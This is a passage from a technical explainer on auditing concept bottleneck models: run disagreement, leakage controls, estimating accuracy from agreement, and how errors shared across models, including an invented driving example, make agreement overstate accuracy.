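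With the last two vocabularies, the models were less accurate when given the true value of every concept. Rounding the models' own predictions, the control for leakage described earlier, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so most of the loss came from leaked information. With the first two vocabularies, true values helped more than rounded ones. The control therefore identified the leaking models without the true values, which the researchers used to confirm the result. They observed the same loss of accuracy on two real datasets.

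Another experiment shows how label accuracy can favour the wrong model. The extractor could not detect whether a robot had knees, although knees mattered to the true rule. When the researchers forced the inference layer to ignore this concept, label accuracy rose because the layer no longer depended on guesses. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one to two points, compared with about eight for the original model, which ended up more accurate. Anyone who plans to have people correct the concepts should compare the models after correction.

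Their Sudoku benchmark shows that small differences in concept accuracy may matter. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. At a lower image resolution, each concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent, the error rate per concept rose from about 1.1% to at least 2.5%. Measuring an error rate of 2.5% to within one point takes about 940 labels, so a small sample would not reliably detect this change.

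### What happened in research on disentanglement

Researchers studying disentangled representations faced the same problem some years earlier. They wanted a network to describe images by separate factors, such as an object's size and colour, without being told what the factors were. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data.

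A rotation shows why. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each follow a standard normal distribution and together determine the image. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The variables u are also independent, follow the same distribution as z and determine the same images, so no statistic of the images can distinguish z from u, even though each u mixes both factors. The problem has the same form as a reasoning shortcut, except that no labels narrow the possibilities.

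The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without access to the true factors. The quantities the models optimised, such as reconstruction quality, were poor predictors of which models were good.

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking models by how well they agree across runs. They trained several models with the same settings but different seeds and compared them in pairs. A model scored highly if each of its informative dimensions matched a single dimension in the other runs, ignoring order and sign. They expected runs that separate the factors correctly to resemble each other, and runs that mix the factors to do so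 in different ways. Across 5,400 models, this ranking performed about as well as rankings that used the true factors.

This is the best precedent for using disagreement as a proxy, but it also shows that the proxy depends on the training method. Nothing in the images favours z over u, so the runs can agree on z only because the method is biased towards those directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*, traced this bias to how pixel variation is distributed in the standard datasets. When they altered the images slightly but kept all the factors intact, the leading VAE-based methods no longer separated the factors. If every run on the altered images learns the same mixed directions, the runs will agree closely and the ranking will be wrong.

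Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020) found in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to choose good models, even if some labels were imprecise. The datasets were mostly synthetic and their factors common, so the difficulty with rare concepts remains. Still, the result suggests using the first hundred labels to choose between existing models.

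### When a result on synthetic scenes carries over

A proxy that works on rendered scenes may fail on photographs because the factors in synthetic data usually vary independently. If a benchmark places pedestrians and crossings at random, a model that confuses them makes frequent mistakes, and separate runs are unlikely to learn the same confusion. In real streets the two appear together, so every run can learn "crossing" for "pedestrian" and still fit the labels. Disagreement between runs would then look like a better proxy on the benchmark than it is in practice.

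Pre-trained image networks make this worse because models that share one also share its errors. Models can also disagree more on photographs even when there is no shortcut, for example because objects are hidden or labels are inconsistent.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a benchmark finding to transfer to real tasks that have the same mechanism, and they intend their benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them. This suggests testing a proxy under a range of conditions instead of in one scene. For the driving example, we could render streets in which 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% of pedestrians are at crossings, train an ensemble on each version and see at what percentage the models' disagreement stops revealing the error. Starting all the models from the same pre-trained network, as in the real project, makes the test more realistic.

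If disagreement fails at 95% and the real streets are at least that uneven, agreement between models is weak evidence about "pedestrian". The remaining labels should then go to photographs that show a person without a crossing or a crossing without a person, which a random sample would seldom include.

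## Read the results together and look for shared errors

Here is an invented audit of a driving model. A vision-language model marked every training photograph for four concepts. The team trained five extractors on these marks, each with a different random seed, and then trained each model's inference layer on drivers' actions. All five models stop if they detect a red light, an obstacle or a pedestrian. Every row after the first gives results only for the model the team wants to use.

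| Test | "Red light" | "Obstacle" | "Wet road" | "Pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which two random runs give different values | 2% | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| Average confidence | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Images on which flipping the value changes the action | 70% | 70% | 0% | 75% |
| Correct values on 100 random labelled images | 97 | 83 | 95 | 96 |
| Photographs, out of 50, on which adding the named thing turns the value to "present" | 48 | 43 | 45 | 2 |

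"Red light" passes every test.

The runs often disagree on "obstacle", mostly on images of cars queueing at a red light. The vision-language model marked these queues as obstacles about half the time, so every extractor gives them a probability near 0.5. Three runs end up slightly above 0.5 and two slightly below, so two random runs differ on 60% of the queues. Queues appear in 15% of images, so this accounts for nine of the 11 percentage points of disagreement. The drivers' actions can't show which label is right because the car has to stop for the light anyway, so the team needs to decide whether a queue is an obstacle. The 83 correct values in the table are based on the assumption that it isn't.

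The "wet road" concept is stable, and the extractor detects wet roads well, but the inference layer doesn't use the concept, so "the car stopped because the road was wet" would be a false explanation.

The "pedestrian" concept is stable, used and confident, but it is wrong because it detects zebra crossings. Of the 100 random images, nine show a person at a crossing, one shows a person elsewhere, three show an empty crossing and 87 show neither. The concept is right on 96 of them, although an extractor that always answered "absent" would be right on 90. Its mistakes lower action accuracy by at most four points, which is easy to overlook. The edits exposed the problem only because the editor placed people away from crossings. To confirm the problem, the team labels 20 photographs of people without a crossing and 20 of empty crossings, and the concept is right on three of the 40.

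### Which explanations fit a pattern of results

Most patterns have more than one explanation, so the next test should be one on which those explanations predict different results.

| Results | Explanations that fit | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs agree, are confident, and flips change the action | The concept is right, or all runs share a mistake | Label or edit images in which the named thing and its usual companions appear apart |
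| Runs disagree and each is confident | The task leaves the concept open, or the runs order or code their concepts differently | Match the outputs across runs, then label images on which they still differ |
| Runs disagree and each is unsure | The definition is vague, the images are unclear, or there is too little training data | Ask two people to label the disputed images; if they agree with each other, more data may help |
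| Runs agree but flips never change the action | The inference layer ignores the concept, or another concept duplicates it | Flip the concept together with its likely duplicates |
| Correcting the concept makes the action wrong | Another concept is wrong on the same image, the exact value carried leaked information, or the learned rule is wrong | Round all values without correcting them, then correct every concept on the affected images |
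| A feature returns in every run but gets different names | The feature is broad, or at least one name is wrong | Test each name on new images from the whole range of activations |
| Edits change the concept but matching real photographs do not | The extractor responds to traces of the editing | Add an irrelevant object with the same tool, and repeat the edit with another tool |

The first row is the hardest to resolve because agreement between runs doesn't rule out a shared error, and some wrong concepts also pass intervention tests.

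### What agreement proves if errors are independent

Agreement can be converted into an estimate of accuracy if the judges make independent errors. A judge here is anything that gives a value for the concept, such as a training run, a vision-language model or a person. Suppose three judges are equally accurate on a yes-or-no concept that is present in half of the images. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p, their agreement rate is

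a = p² + (1 − p)²

If each pair agrees on 82% of images, p could be 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It could also be 0.1, because 0.01 + 0.81 gives the same total, so agreement rates can't distinguish a vocabulary from its exact opposite.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate error rates without knowing the true answers. It applies the method to patient records, in which several observers may report the same fact differently. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the observers' reports, with more weight given to observers who seem reliable, and re-estimating each observer's error rates from those answers.

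Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, work from the agreement rates directly. If judges 1 and 2 have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share e₁₂ of the inputs, then

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If the errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three judges, we can solve for the three unknown accuracies using the three pairwise agreement rates. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time, although accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well.

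Platanios and colleagues exclude the reversed solution by assuming that every judge does better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for classifiers trained on labels for the thing they judge, but not for concepts learned only from task labels, as the many flipped runs in the XOR experiment showed.

If the concept isn't balanced, knowing roughly how common it is can rule out a reversal. Suppose judges report a red light in 26% of images. That could happen if red lights appear in 20% of images and the judges are 90% accurate, or if red lights appear in 80% and the judges are 10% accurate. Traffic statistics could show which is true, but they would not reveal whether the judges were confusing red lights with something else about equally common.

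The 2014 experiments used classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Each classifier used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs near it, to decide whether the phrase named a river, a fruit or another kind of thing. Error rates estimated from three classifiers, assuming independent errors, were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of the estimates were impossible. Two classifiers were wrong about the same phrase about nine times more often than if their errors had been independent, although NELL's developers had tried to make them independent.

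Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption of independence and looked for the error rates that fit the agreement rates with as little dependence between errors as possible. With four classifiers, the average deviation fell to 0.5 points. On a second dataset, of brain scans, it was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The method works well when judges use different evidence, but it selects the error rates that imply the least dependence even if the judges share most of their errors.

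Logical rules in a vocabulary provide another check. A later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds constraints between classes, such as two classes excluding each other. If an extractor reports both "red light" and "green light" for the same traffic light, at least one value is wrong. This check catches contradictions, but an extractor that consistently swaps two concepts may not violate any constraint.

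### How shared errors look like accuracy

Three copies of one model that is right on 60% of images always agree, so a = 1 and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% (or 0%). Choosing the least dependent solution also wrongly gives 100%. Because the copies always agree, their joint error rate equals the individual error rate e, so the dependence is e − e². This is 0.24 at the true error rate of 0.4 and zero at an error rate of zero.

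Errors that are only partly shared have a similar effect. Suppose three judges are all wrong on the same 10% of images, and each is independently wrong on 5% of the rest. Each judge is then right on 85.5% of images. Any two agree on 91.5%, which the formula converts into an estimated accuracy of 95.5%. This estimate is ten points too high because the formula doesn't detect the shared errors.

In the driving audit, two runs agree about "pedestrian" on 98% of images, which implies an accuracy of 99% or 1%. Accuracy on the 40 photographs that separate people from crossings is 7.5%. This is close to the 1% solution because "crossing" is the exact opposite of "pedestrian" on those images.

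With four or more judges, we can test part of the independence assumption without labels. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) bases its method on a pattern that independent errors produce in the covariances between judges. For balanced concepts, the pattern implies that q₁₂ × q₃₄ = q₁₃ × q₂₄, where q = 2a − 1 and a is the rate at which a pair of judges agrees. Suppose judges 1 and 2 share a pre-trained network and agree on 95% of images, while every other pair agrees on 82%. The products are 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58 and 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, so some errors are not independent. But if all four judges share the same mistakes and every pair agrees on 95%, both products are 0.81 and the test doesn't detect the shared errors.

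### How much real models share their errors

Recent measurements come mostly from language models, but they suggest that independence is rare. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, this rate was about seven points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for those factors. (On a yes-or-no concept, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the quantity to measure is how often they are wrong together.)

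Several studies convert error correlation into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five runs with an error correlation of ρ = 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent judges. As the number of runs grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so adding more runs of the same kind soon barely increases it.

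Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between this panel and a panel of independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models that answer questions about images, the task closest to concept labelling among these studies.

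| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Bugaud, vision-language models | 17 | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across | 2.9 |

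Bugaud computed the effective number with a different formula, so that row is only roughly comparable. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures independent information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

A large group of models that share an error can outvote a model that is right. On 2.5% of the questions in one of Bugaud's datasets, the best model was mostly right, but the weighted vote was always wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

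*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that the type of network affected which ordinary image classifiers shared errors, even when the training data was the same. On CIFAR-10, two convolutional networks shared many errors with each other but few with other kinds of classifier. The researchers expect errors to become more correlated as more models build on the same pre-trained networks.

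### When the judge shares parts with the model

Shared errors can be severe in a concept audit. In one bottleneck design that Stammer and colleagues reproduced for comparison, the same CLIP network encodes the image and scores the concepts. If CLIP confuses people with crossings, the concept scores will contain the same error, and checking them with CLIP will probably confirm the error.

Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect by using one model as a judge and grading the others against its answers. This method marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong.

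Sharing a backbone doesn't always lead to a large bias, though. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), graders built on Gemini and R1 scored their own model's proofs too high, but a grader built on o3 did not. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) used Qwen models to build and grade a test of vision-language models, then regraded all the answers with a GPT model. The leading Qwen model lost only 0.8 points and stayed first. A model from another family lost 4.6 points, because the new judge was stricter about borderline answers. A change of judge can therefore change scores for reasons other than shared errors, so the answers on which the two judges differ are worth reading.

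A panel of judges also needs to be checked against people. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses a council of five vision-language models to rate the explanations of concept bottleneck models, and compares the council with 2,700 human judgments about which of two explanations was better. Adding up the five scores reproduced 71% of clear human preferences, compared with 63% for the best single judge and 50% expected by chance. A majority vote of the five reproduced only 52%, so it matters a great deal how the judges are combined.

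These are preferences about explanations, and the council saw the image's true class when it gave them, so they don't show how well it would judge concept values.

### Vary what could cause the mistake

Adding a run that differs only in its random seed usually provides the least independent information. Hossain and colleagues trained the same judge model with two different seeds, and adding the second version raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11. Varying the seed is still useful for finding concepts that the task leaves open, but finding a shared error requires changing whatever the runs have in common.

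In the driving audit, all five extractors learned from one vision-language model's marks and from the same streets. Marks from a different model might help, but that model could make the same mistake if it learned from similar photographs. Images from a place where people often cross away from marked crossings would test the suspected confusion more directly. A different pre-trained network and an extractor that sees only small patches of the image are also worth trying.

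Choosing models from different families is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *SynthAVE* and Bugaud found higher error correlations within families than across them. Hossain and colleagues did not find this on their main dataset, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by mixing strong and weak models, but on their main dataset a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was more accurate (93.3%, against 91.5% for the mixed panel). In an audit, the weaker models can help find suspicious images even if the final concept values come from the strongest model.

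When many judges come from one family, giving each family a single vote limits that family's influence. This raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on the Bugaud questions that the weighted vote had always got wrong, but lowered it by 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions.

A small labelled sample shows whether any of these changes worked. *LAION-C* (2025) describes a suitable measure, error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

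κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two extractors are each right on 96 of 100 images. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 92.3% of images. If they make the same four mistakes, κ is 1. If they share only two of the four, they are both right or both wrong on 96% of images, and κ is 0.48. Four mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, so it is better to measure κ on images chosen for their difficulty.

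### What the audit report should contain

Another person should be able to repeat the tests and find errors that all the models share. That takes more than a table of averages:

- **Definitions.** What each concept means, including borderline cases such as a queue of cars.
- **The task.** The rule, the concept combinations assumed to occur in training, and the values that the labels leave open.
- **The models.** Every run, including discarded ones and the reason for discarding them, with its seed, training data, pre-trained parts and source of concept labels. A list of what the runs have in common is especially useful.
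- **The outputs.** Each model's concept values and action for every test image, so that others can recompute agreement and entropy.
- **The changes.** Which values or images the team changed, who or what supplied the new values, and what the controls showed.
- **The labels.** How the team chose the images, how many people labelled each one, what those people could see, and whether anyone also used the labels for training.
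- **The judges.** The exact version, instructions and settings of any model used as a judge, and how well it matched people on a sample.
- **The decisions.** The threshold for each test, whether the team set it before seeing the results, and which explanations remain for each concept.

In the driving audit, the entry for "pedestrian" might read: "Five runs agree on 98% of image pairs, but all five learned from labels produced by the same vision-language model. On 40 photographs showing either a person or a crossing, but not both, the concept was right on three and matched 'zebra crossing' on the other 37. Renaming it would correct the explanation, but the car would still fail to stop for people away from crossings, so the extractor needs retraining."
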